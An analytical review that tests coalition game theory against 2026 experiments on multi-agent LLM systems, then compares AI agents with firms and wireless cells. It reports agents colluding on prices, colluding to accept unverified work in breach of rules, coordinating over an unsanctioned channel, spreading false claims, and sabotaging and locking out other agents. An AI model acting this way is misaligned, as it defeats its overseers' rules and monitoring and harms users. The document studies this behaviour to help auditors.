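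Other work suggests that stated preferences are a poor substitute for observed choices. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, let 50 agents contact each other freely on simulated social media, and ran the same world ten times. The agents first wrote to many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Personality only weakly predicted which pairs would last, and agents showed no preference for others from their own region. In earlier studies, agents asked to pick partners strongly preferred similar ones. The studies used different models and set-ups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

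The experiment by Alisch and colleagues has no payoffs, so it can't show whether the pairs were stable in the theory's sense. It does show that repeating a run is useful. Some pairs formed in several of the ten worlds, more often than expected from the agents' general sociability. The researchers did not find this with other models or sets of personalities.

A system prompt can also change which partners an agent chooses. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with a conscientious personality mostly passed over conscientious partners and chose vigilant or open ones. The different system prompts in the study by Guo and colleagues may therefore have affected the agents' preferences as well as their skills.

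### A test with known answers

A better test would use a fixed communication graph and a game in which working together pays. The game should have a stable partition that the researchers know in advance, and the agents should see the payoffs. The software project from the first section provides a suitable network, a line that runs from the first coder to the planner, the second coder, the tester and the reviewer. The payoffs could be:

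| Group | Points for each member |
|---|---|
| Planner and tester | 5 |
| Planner and both coders | 4 |
| Tester and reviewer | 3 |
| Planner and one coder | 2 |
| Any agent alone | 1 |
| Any other group | 0 |

Only one of the 16 partitions the line allows is stable. It puts the planner with both coders and the tester with the reviewer. In this partition, every agent has the highest score it can get in any feasible coalition. It passes all five tests from the section on stability, and no other partition passes any of them. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on whether groups can refuse newcomers or whether agents can leave together. A partition picked at random would be the stable one about 6% of the time.

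To test whether the graph matters, the experiment should let the planner and tester form a pair if they manage to agree, even though they are not a feasible coalition. Both would gain by working together, but they could agree only if the second coder passed on their messages, and the second coder would then drop from 4 points to 1. If the planner and tester often agree anyway, the network restricts these agents less than the theory assumes.

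Before the game, each model should pass a screening test on reading payoffs. Ali required 23 correct decisions out of 24, and a smaller Qwen model failed with 22. The experimenters should shuffle the roles and starting groups between episodes, and sometimes replace the role names with neutral labels, since a model may expect planners and coders to belong together regardless of the payoffs. Each game should run once with an instruction to maximize points, to test whether the agents can follow the payoffs, and once without it, to test whether they do so unprompted.

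Measurements should use current models. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to form stable groups more often because their answers are more consistent. But in *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently act selfishly in one-off games where each player gains by not cooperating. If newer models put more weight on their own payoffs, they might leave the groups that the 2024 models stayed in.

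At the end of each episode, the experimenters would score stability twice. For stated stability, they would ask the agents about every move that the network allows. In the predicted partition there are only seven: each agent could leave to be alone, the second coder could join the tester and reviewer, and the tester could join the planner and coders. For payoff stability, they would look up the same moves in the table of points. The two scores can disagree:

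| | No agent would earn more elsewhere | Some agent would earn more elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agent says it would move | The partition is stable on both scores | The agents misread the payoffs or want something else |
| Some agent says it would move | The agents misread the payoffs or want something else | The agents have not settled |

When the scores disagree, the experimenters can ask the agents how many points they would earn in each group. An agent that answers incorrectly has misread the payoffs. An agent that answers correctly but still prefers the group where it would earn fewer points is probably pursuing something else, and the experimenters need to find out what before using the theory to predict its groups.

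## Checking the model against observed groups of AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 let language-model agents form groups. The experiments weren't designed to test coalition theory, but they are relevant to its main assumptions: that links determine which agents can work together, that agents stay in a group for what they get from it, that each agent decides for itself, and that separate groups don't affect each other. When an assumption fails, changing the graph or the preferences in the model can sometimes fix the problem.

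### Colluding without a channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

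If an analyst draws links only for direct channels, the second version has no links. Eight agents would then have eight feasible coalitions, each a single agent, and no cartel could form. If the analyst instead links all the agents that post on the board and read it, a cartel becomes possible, and the number of feasible coalitions rises to 255. But if public prices count as links, nearly every market is fully linked, and the graph no longer excludes any coalition.

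Matching prices don't prove that a group exists. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which is mainly about pairs that break a rule together, includes a small trial with five buyers and five sellers. In every session, all five sellers asked the same price each hour. Even sellers whose memory and chat Cahyono had erased read the public record of trades and matched the prices in it. Each seller had only one item to sell per hour, so it gained nothing by undercutting the others, and the sellers needed no agreement to keep prices equal. High prices aren't proof either, because in a separate trial with two sellers, new agents set prices above the monopoly level from the start.

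An auditor therefore needs to know whether a seller would gain by undercutting the others. In the type of game Anthropic used, a seller normally would, so that result is better evidence of collusion. But Anthropic doesn't report how many runs produced that result or how far prices rose above cost.

Agents may also use links that the developer did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A graph drawn only from the system's design would have missed those links.

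### Adding a private channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added a link between two agents to see whether they would form a coalition. The agents in each team divided up work, such as software tickets, and were told to maximize the whole team's reward. They all shared a public channel, and the researchers gave two agents, picked at random, a private channel as well, without hinting that they should collude. They tested 19 models with and without the private channel, using the same ten random seeds each time.

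The researchers measured collusion in two ways. The first was *coalition advantage*. For each agent, they calculated how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The pair had an advantage if its members' average missed reward was lower than the other agents' average. For the second measure, a language model scored the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

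With the private channel, coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time. The paper's test also found no reliable effect, with an average increase of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The message score did rise reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), but the change is small. On one of the scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In a private message quoted in the paper, an agent only says which task it is taking and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work.

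Nakamura and colleagues then extended the test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, from 10 seeds to 50. Its coalition advantage rose by a statistically significant 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). But they had picked this model because its first result was high, so the estimate may be too large. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

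These results fit the theory fairly well. A link makes a coalition feasible but gives its members no reason to form it, and in these runs every agent had the same goal. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its own combined reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the message score rose by at least a point in 15. The private channel was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the agents' instructions.

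An agent can also have influence that the graph doesn't show. In a simulation of hospitals, every agent could talk to every other. Most agents ran departments, but one, the provisioner, moved supplies between hospitals. Some agents were told to form a coalition, either with the provisioner or with departments only. When the aim was to raise the coalition's own reward, members of coalitions with the provisioner missed 0.02 to 0.08 of what they could have earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Members of department-only coalitions that pursued this aim without lowering the hospitals' total missed 0.20 to 0.32.

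On a fully linked graph, the provisioner has the same links as every other agent, so the graph doesn't distinguish it. The analyst can fix this by changing the departments' preferences so that they all rank coalitions with the provisioner higher. An auditor should also watch agents that control shared resources, even if they have no more links than the others.

### The network the agents believe they have

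El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four agents, each a different model, choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing. A hare was always worth 3 points. Before choosing, each agent sent a one-word message. The researchers varied who could see whose messages, and whether the agents knew about these limits. The table shows how often all four hunted the stag, in 20 games of five rounds per version:

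| | Everyone sees everyone | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know the limits | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents don't know | 100% | 100% | 80% |

All three networks are connected, so the team of four is feasible on each, and it is every agent's best outcome. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the shape of the network to matter. Stricter rules for feasible coalitions don't explain the results either. Bilò and colleagues require one member to have a direct link to all the others. This allows the team on the star but not on the ring, while informed agents failed on both. Requiring a link between every two members would rule out the team on both, but then uninformed agents could not have succeeded.

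The result changed because of what the agents knew, so the model has to be fixed by changing their preferences. An agent that knows it is missing some messages may value the team less, because it gets nothing if another member hunts a hare.

The wording of the instructions may explain part of the gap. Informed agents also got a prompt to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. Uninformed agents didn't learn how many players there were. Even when every message was visible, the rate was 70% with one set of instructions and 100% with the other.

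### Distance and position

The theory treats a group as either connected or not, but how far apart its members are can also matter. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on six kinds of network: fully linked, a line, a star and three kinds of random network. Some agents spread false claims about when colleagues were free for meetings. When each of these agents made a claim about a different colleague, the other agents on the fully linked and star networks often didn't believe the claims. Agents on those networks are at most two links apart and could check claims with each other. The rule of Bilò and colleagues partly captures this, since a direct coordinator also keeps any two members within two links.

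Agents on a connected network can still fail to reach an outcome that would be best for all of them. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which each agent had three fixed neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Every agent would have earned the most if all 16 had used the same letter.

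Across 432 runs, more competing letters survived on networks with tight clusters or long paths between agents. On these networks, agents with longer memories got stuck with several letters sooner. On the other networks, agents with longer memories took longer to settle. The best outcome was available and the agents wanted it, so neither a different graph nor different preferences would explain this. The analyst has to follow the agents' moves, as in the section on regrouping.

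An agent's position in the network matters too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar game with two words and up to 100,000 agents. They used the choice probabilities of four language models for every possible memory of the last five rounds, instead of querying a model at every step. Once the agents had agreed on a word, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to change the convention.

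On a network of 10,000 agents where a few had far more links than the rest, the median was about 3% (roughly 260 agents) if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% (roughly 1,600) if their positions were random, and 35% (roughly 3,490) if they held the least connected ones. The count of feasible coalitions doesn't reflect this difference. An auditor who ranks groups by size alone could overlook a small group of well-connected agents.

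Fewer links usually made agreement slower. Copies of the model QwQ-32B took up to 12 times as long to agree when each had only four links as when all were linked, and at most 1.8 times as long when each had 16. For one pair of words, however, copies of Llama 3.1 always agreed on two sparse networks but never did when everyone was linked. This success disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, which suggests that it depended on repeated contact with the same neighbours.

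These two experiments are about conventions, so they are only indirect evidence about coalitions. Agents can use the same word without admitting each other to a group or sharing a payoff.

### What a connected group is worth

In Myerson's model, a connected group earns its full value however its members are linked. Yang and colleagues tested teams in a game where agents gather resources and make tools. Time spent thinking and talking counted against a limit. The table shows the average scores over five runs:

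| Team | No communication | A leader directs the others | Agents speak in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| Six GPT-5.4 agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |

The scores varied widely between runs, but for GPT-5.4, communication clearly did more harm than good. A leader may have helped the six weaker agents. An analyst can fix the model by measuring each group's value on the network that group uses. With this change, a new link could lower the value of a group that was already connected, which can't happen in Myerson's model.

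The analyst also can't safely infer a group's value from what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, and they could see which was better only by combining facts that individual members held. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A formula that values a group by its members' combined abilities, like the one Guo and colleagues used, would overrate most of these groups.

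### Groups that outlast their reward

Cahyono studied whether two agents that have started to collude will stop once they are no longer rewarded for it. In each episode of a game, each agent checked a piece of code for bugs, sent the other a summary of its work, and accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the other's complete log, but the logs were too long to send through the channel, so the agents had to reject to follow the rules. Accepting usually earned more points, because agents were rewarded for verdicts that matched whether the work was right.

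An episode counted as collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions. There were 15 pairs for each of three models, and both agents in a pair used the same model. The table shows how often they went on colluding:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
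| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The points give the agents little reason to stop accepting each other's work, so the fact that they continue doesn't show that payoffs matter little once a group has formed. Suppose both agents' work is right. Each agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is correct and 10 if its partner's is, so both get 20 if they accept each other's work and nothing if they reject it. The penalty lowers the 20 to 10, which is still more than nothing. An agent that stops accepting while its partner continues also gets 10, because it avoids the penalty but gives a wrong verdict. When the reward stops, every choice earns nothing. With the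 penalty or without the reward, neither agent gains points by changing its verdict alone, so the theory can count the pair as stable.

That changes if agents sometimes make mistakes. Under the penalty, an agent then gains a little on average by rejecting, so a single agent has only a weak incentive to stop. The pair still does better by accepting as long as each agent is right more than three quarters of the time.

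The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the theory. Pairs with and without their memories had the same instructions and points at stake, but only those with their memories kept colluding. A fixed ranking of groups can't represent this difference, but preferences that depend on past episodes can, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob. The analyst then has to measure those preferences again after the agents have worked together.

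The effects of smaller changes to memory varied by model. Erasing only the past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, pairs that could remember only their last five episodes colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next 25. Pairs with full memories colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. The collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, so these agents may have been responding to payoffs they remembered.

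Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new one. After the reward had stopped, the new agents never accepted unverified work, which ended the pair's collusion. But the remaining agents still accepted it in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of their verdicts. The GPT-6-Luna rate was still 73% when the remaining agents were told about the replacement. In a hedonic game, an agent's choice depends on who its partners are, but much of the behaviour here persisted after the partner changed.

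When the reward continued, collusion often returned within five episodes:

| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model from the remaining agent. The theory fits this case better, since the reward gives any newcomer a reason to join. Replacing one agent is a poor remedy while the reward remains. Removing the original problem, by letting the channel carry complete logs, worked much better. The agents then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had made faulty.

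Agents that colluded on one rule didn't cooperate on everything. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". All 60 answers from colluding agents were honest. In the theory, a coalition is a group for all purposes, so these pairs fit that definition only if the analyst models each rule or task separately.

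With only two agents, the study can't show how agents choose between groups. Cahyono also used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. On a different task, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

The stag hunt provides clearer evidence that some agents ignore their payoffs. In one version, El Mir and colleagues replaced one player with a program that always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. Hunting the stag was then always the worse choice, and the agents could see this from earlier rounds. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched to hares for good in every game. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. On average, the models that usually switched earned 2.42 points per round and the others 0.45. The analyst could model Qwen and Llama as having a preference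 for trying to cooperate, but would have to infer it from their behaviour, because it doesn't follow from the points.

### Copies that choose alike

The tests for single moves assume that one agent moves while the others stay where they are, but copies of a model may all make the same move at once. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated game in which agents could talk and each could gain by betraying the others, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

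This can stop agents from reaching a stable partition. Suppose an agent alone gets 1 point, each member of a pair gets 2, each member of a group of three gets 4, and members of larger groups get nothing. Two agents are working as a pair, and three copies of a model are each alone. If one copy joins the pair, the other two can form a second pair, and nobody wants to move again. But each copy expects to gain the same 3 points by joining. If they all join at once, the group has five members and everyone gets nothing.

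If the operator lets only one agent move at a time, for example with the shared log described in the section on regrouping, the usual tests for single moves apply again. Without such a rule, the tests don't describe these agents, and a group of copies may break up all at once. Treating the copies as one player doesn't work here, because they aren't pursuing a common goal and their identical choices hurt them.

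In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that if a situation leads one copy of a model to act against its developer's intentions, the other copies are likely to do the same. Many agents could then act this way at once without having agreed to. A search for coalitions could miss this, because the copies need no links to each other.

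Agents that independently make identical choices can also look like they are colluding. To check, an auditor could run the same agents without letting them observe each other and measure how often their choices still match. Only agreement beyond that level suggests coordination. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and often come from different developers.

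### Groups that get in each other's way

Hedonic preferences ignore what other groups do, so the model fails when groups share a resource that can run out. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. The analyst can fix the model by making each agent's payoff depend on how many others use the same resource, but the game is then no longer hedonic, and the theorems about forests may not hold.

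Open conflict is harder to fit into the theory. For each model it tested, Anthropic asked three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents of every model came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. In many runs, one agent won by cutting off the others' access to the machine.

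The researchers ran this 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which all three agents had to accept. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. In some of the Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out, then restored their access.

A hedonic game doesn't apply here because each agent's success depended on what the other two did, even though each started alone. Models in which a group's value depends on how the others are grouped, such as that of Chalkiadakis and colleagues, can represent this dependence. But an agent that cuts off another's access is removing the other agent's links, not joining or leaving a group, and the theory takes the network as given.

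The truces are easier to describe as coalitions, but the theory alone isn't enough to predict whether they should last. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had given them. If only that task counts, a loser gets nothing from the truce. Whether it would do better by leaving depends on its chances in a renewed fight, which an analyst would have to estimate separately. The agents may also have cared about more than the task, since many that made peace asked for a human to step in. All the models had the same task, so the difference between 98% truces and mostly force or stalemate must come from the models themselves. An analyst therefore can't assume that one model's preferences hold for another.

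## Comparing AI agents with firms and wireless cells

Some of the assumptions that fail for AI agents also fail for firms and radios. Firms compete for the same customers, and a radio's signal interferes with receivers outside its group. Coalition games have still been useful to economists, who use them to explain how firms form, and to engineers, who use them to design radios that form good groups. An auditor of AI agents wants to predict groups that nobody designed, which is harder than explaining firms or designing radios.

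### Firms as coalitions

In one application the players are workers and each coalition is a firm. Axtell (2015), in *Endogenous Dynamics of Multi-Agent Firms*, simulates 120 million workers, about as many as the US private sector employs. A firm's output depends on its members' total effort $E$:

$$O(E) = aE + bE^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

Because $\beta$ is above 1, people produce more together. With $a = b = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, two workers who each put in one unit of effort produce 2 each on their own. As a team they produce 6, or 3 each.

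Members share the output equally, and each decides how to divide their time between work and leisure. In a team of ten, a worker receives only a tenth of what their extra effort produces. With the same numbers, workers who value income and leisure equally spend 58% of their time working if they are alone, 42% in a pair and 14% in a team of ten. They are better off in a pair than alone, but worse off in a team of ten.

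Workers in the simulation periodically look for a better job or start a new firm. The most productive workers eventually leave large firms, which then decline, so no firm lasts forever. Yet the distribution of firm sizes stays steady. Turnover is also high among real firms. Axtell cites figures that each month about one US worker in 40 changes employer and one firm in 60 closes. The model therefore explains constant regrouping but doesn't predict a stable partition.

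*Firm Formation with Complementarities* (Roessler and Koellinger, 2009) models a market in which anyone can become an entrepreneur by founding a firm and bidding for workers, whose productivity depends on who manages them. If everyone knows how productive each worker would be under each manager, the resulting payoffs are in the core. Each worker has one job and one manager, so the firms form a partition and every organization chart is a tree. But these trees result from the entrepreneurs' choices and don't restrict who can leave.

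In *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* (Demange, 2004), the hierarchy does restrict which groups can leave. A large group may gain from coordinating but fail to find an arrangement that every possible subgroup accepts. A hierarchy reduces the number of subgroups that must accept the arrangement, from 1,023 to 143 in the ten-agent example from the section on networks. A department head can leave with some of the staff, but two workers from different departments can't leave together without the managers who connect them. Subordinates still have some power, which *On stability and incentives in hierarchies* (Demange, 2001) also emphasizes.

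This describes decisions inside a firm better than it describes resignations. Two employees from different departments may need their managers' approval to start a joint project, but they can meet after work and found a company without it.

### Wireless cells

A wireless cell is the area that one base station serves. Cells that use the same frequency interfere with each other, so nearby stations may gain by cooperating. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) describes receivers that pool the signals they pick up and decode them together. This turns interference between members into useful data, although signals from outside the group still interfere. If the receivers can exchange data without using extra resources, cooperating never leaves them worse off, and the group of all receivers is stable.

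Exchanging data usually takes power. In another example, transmitters share their antennas to send data faster as a group. Each group has a fixed amount of power per time slot and must use some of it to pass data between members. The power needed for this rises with the number of members and the distance between them. If it exceeds the fixed amount, the group can't transmit and its value is zero. Distance therefore limits which groups are worth forming, much as a communication graph limits which ones are feasible.

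Cooperation can also make some errors more common. Some radios are allowed to use a frequency only when its licensed user is silent. When they pool their observations, they miss the licensed user less often but raise more false alarms. Saad and colleagues simulated 30 such radios, limiting false alarms to 10%. Cooperation reduced the rate of missed detections by up to 86.6% per radio, and the radios formed many small groups instead of a few large ones.

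### Merge and split

In the last two examples, the radios form groups by *merge-and-split*, an approach that Hasan and colleagues credit to Apt and Witzel (2009). Groups merge if their members prefer the combined group, and a group splits if its members prefer the smaller groups. The designer chooses what "prefer" means. Under the *utilitarian order*, the total value must rise. Under the *Pareto order*, at least one member must gain and none may lose.

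Suppose four base stations stand in a line, 1–2–3–4, and each group can carry the following amount of data:

| Group | Data carried |
|---|---|
| Any station alone | 4 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 |
| Three neighbouring stations | 13 |
| All four | 16 |

The stations start alone, with a total of 16, and use the utilitarian order. If stations 2 and 3 are closest, they may merge first, which raises the total to 19. No further step raises it. Adding station 1 or 4 to the pair would lower the total to 17, and merging all four or splitting the pair would lower it to 16.

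If 1 and 2 merge first instead, the total rises to 18, and then to 20 when 3 and 4 merge. This partition is also final, so the order of the steps determines which partition the stations reach. If all four start as one group, they can reach the better partition in one step by splitting into two pairs.

Under this order, merge-and-split always ends, because each step raises the total value and there are only finitely many ways to group the stations. But the first result, with 2 and 3 together, isn't core stable even if the stations can share the value as they like. Stations 2 and 3 have 11 between them, so one of them gets at most 5.5. That station and its outer neighbour, which gets 4, have at most 9.5 in total, but they could get 10 as a pair. Merge-and-split doesn't form this pair because a station can't leave one group and join another in the same step.

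Saad and colleagues describe a stronger kind of stability that avoids this problem. If a partition with this property exists, every sequence of merges and splits leads to it, and under the utilitarian order it has the highest possible total. No such partition exists here, since merges and splits can lead the stations to two different partitions.

The Pareto order would forbid some of these merges if the shares were unequal. For example, if stations 1 and 2 split their 10 into 7 and 3, station 2 would fall from 4 to 3. The utilitarian order would still allow that merge. The Pareto order therefore suits players that can refuse a loss, while the utilitarian order suits radios with a single operator.

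### Firms, cells and AI agents compared

| | Firms | Wireless cells | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player is | A worker or owner | A base station or radio | A running AI system |
| Can someone copy it? | No | Only by installing more hardware | Yes, quickly |
| Can it be in several groups? | Sometimes, with a second job | Depends on the design | Often |
| What fixes the links | Acquaintance, contracts and law | Distance and power | Channels, permissions and contracts |
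| Where preferences come from | Personal wishes or profit | A formula the engineers write | Training, instructions and owners |
| Can an analyst measure them? | Mostly from past choices | Yes | Partly, with repeated tests |
| What enforces agreements | Courts and reputation | The device's programming | Software for access, often nothing for promises |
| Effect on outsiders | Competition and prices | Interference | Competition, shared resources and harm to users |
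| What makes leaving costly | Job search and lost seniority | Power and messages | Lost context and new credentials |

Radios fit the model best, largely because engineers program both the radios' preferences and the rule they follow for changing groups. An operator of AI agents could run merge-and-split on the platform and assign the teams, but this wouldn't show which teams the agents would form if they chose for themselves.

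### Where AI agents fit better than firms

An employer can forbid two employees to work together, but they may still meet elsewhere. A permission system can block an AI agent's access to another agent or to the files they would both need. If the agents have no other channel, it is then clearer which coalitions are feasible than it is with people.

Analysts can also observe AI agents more closely. They can log each agent's payoff, restore the agent to an earlier state and offer it a different group. An economist can't rerun an employee's decision with a different offer, so repeated tests of an agent give much better evidence than a single employee's career does. However, they don't reveal why the agent made a choice, and a new prompt may change the result.

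Theorems about where a series of moves ends are also more relevant to AI agents than to workers, because AI agents could move much faster. As shown in the section on regrouping, ten agents with symmetric values may need up to 450 moves to settle. AI agents could make these moves in hours. At the US rate of one job change per 40 workers each month, ten workers would make one move every four months, so 450 moves would take 150 years. Their preferences and the economy would change long before then.

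An AI agent often loses little by leaving a team, since it has no home to sell or pension to give up. But it may have to leave behind the team's files and its record of the work. Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. An agent that has worked with a team for a week may therefore be much harder to replace than one that has just started.

### Where they fit worse, and what could help

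The theory starts from a fixed list of players, but an owner of AI agents can add to the list by copying an agent. Suppose two agents with different owners split a payment of 12 equally, and anyone can join the team. If the first owner adds a copy that does nothing, each of the three agents gets 4, so that owner's share rises from 6 to 8. A worker can't gain in this way, and a radio company would at least have to buy another radio.

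Treating the owners as the players solves this problem, because each owner then gets one share no matter how many agents it runs. But this model can't show agents working against their owner, so an auditor who suspects that needs a second model with the individual agents as players.

One AI agent may answer requests from several teams at once, while a worker has limited hours. *Constitutions and Groups* (Mauleon, 2017) models overlapping groups, each with a constitution that governs changes in its membership. This model suits agents that need one team's permission to join and another's to leave. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* also allows overlapping teams. It starts with a weak test of stability, then strengthens it in two ways.

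Overlap greatly increases the number of possible answers. The five agents on the software project can form 10 teams of two or more. There are 16 partitions if each agent can be in only one team, but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations if any set of teams can exist at once. The analyst also has to know how an agent values each combination of teams, since a second job may slow down the first. The theorems about stable partitions on forests no longer apply when teams overlap.

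In a *partition function game*, a group's value depends on how everyone else is grouped. Radios need such a model because one group's signals can interfere with another's. Some engineers avoid it by assuming that all outsiders band together to jam the group's signal. The group's value then depends only on its own members, but the assumption may be far too pessimistic. It would be just as crude for software agents competing for a server or a customer.

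Chalkiadakis and colleagues offer a more realistic version, in which a group that considers leaving assigns a probability to each way the others might regroup. In their example, four agents share 120 equally, so agents 1 and 2 have 60 between them. If they leave, they will earn either 100 or 10, depending on how the others regroup. If both outcomes are equally likely, they expect 55 and stay. They would leave if the probability of earning 100 were above 56%.

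An analyst could estimate these probabilities by running the same agents many times, which is impossible with firms. But the estimates hold only if the agents behave as they did in the tests. Using probabilities also means that a stable partition may not be the most valuable one. The analyst could instead assume that the others regroup in the worst way, but Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that finding this worst case is NP-hard even for a single agent on a line network.

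Hierarchies guarantee a stable outcome when groups harm each other, but not always when groups benefit each other. But Currarini (2007), in *Group Stability of Hierarchies in Games with Spillovers*, finds that when groups harm each other, a hierarchy can destabilize outcomes that would be stable without it, while when groups benefit each other, it keeps all such outcomes stable. Demange wrote in 2024 that there are no general results on stable groupings with effects across groups, so an analyst has to solve each case with such effects separately.

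AI agents may be able to choose their links by opening a channel or cutting off another agent's access, whereas a radio can't easily change its distance from another. Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, study players who form and cut links in their own interest, and show that the most efficient network isn't always stable. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) lets players choose both their links and their actions, and finds that stable networks have simple shapes under certain conditions on how links and actions affect payoffs. Because the graph isn't fixed in these models, an analyst can't use it to rule out coalitions in advance.

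**Roles within a group.** Two agents may want to work together but disagree about which should be the orchestrator. A hedonic game leaves this out, because it describes a group only by its members. *Internal Hierarchy and Stable Coalition Structures* (Morelli and Park, 2014) models players who consider both a coalition's power and their own rank in it. Measuring preferences over ranks takes much more work. Four agents can form only one group of four, but they can rank themselves within it in 24 ways, and each agent may value these rankings differently.

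Software can enforce who may open a file, but it can't always make an agent keep a promise to pay another agent later. Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Human organizations can have a similar problem. Ferreira and Li (2026) note in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* that self-governing organizations can't rely on outside parties to enforce contracts.

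A court may enforce contracts that owners sign, which is another reason to treat owners as the players. A platform can also hold a payment until the work is finished. If neither is possible, the analyst can use a hedonic game with fixed payoffs, in which a coalition cannot keep a valuable member by paying it more.

### A checklist for a given system

Two examples show how to judge whether the model fits. The first is a team from Anthropic's game-building experiment, in which one agent was the "CEO" and the others had instructions to take assignments from it. All of them shared a forum and a code repository. The second is an imagined open market in which agents for different companies buy and sell parts.

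| Question | Team with a CEO | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the agents or their owners choose their groups? | Mostly no, the CEO assigns work | Yes |
| 2. Do their interests differ? | Not by design | Yes |
| 3. Is the list of players fixed? | Yes, during a run | No, owners can add agents |
| 4. Do the links stay fixed? | Yes, the forum connects everyone | No, contracts and access change |
| 5. Is each player in one group at a time? | Only if the CEO assigns one task at a time | No, a seller can serve many buyers |
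| 6. Does a group's payoff depend only on its members? | No, one group's code can conflict with another's | No, sellers compete |
| 7. Can the analyst measure preferences? | Yes, by repeating runs | Only for agents it can test |

The analyst needs a coalition game only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes. Otherwise, the problem is to assign the agents well, and stability matters little. The answers to the other questions determine which extensions the analyst needs.

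For the team with a CEO, the operator should therefore look for the best assignment of agents to tasks. An auditor who doubts that the agents share one goal can still use the model to examine which of them might band together. The organization chart would be misleading here because it is a star with the CEO at the centre, while the forum links every agent to every other. The theorems for trees therefore don't apply.

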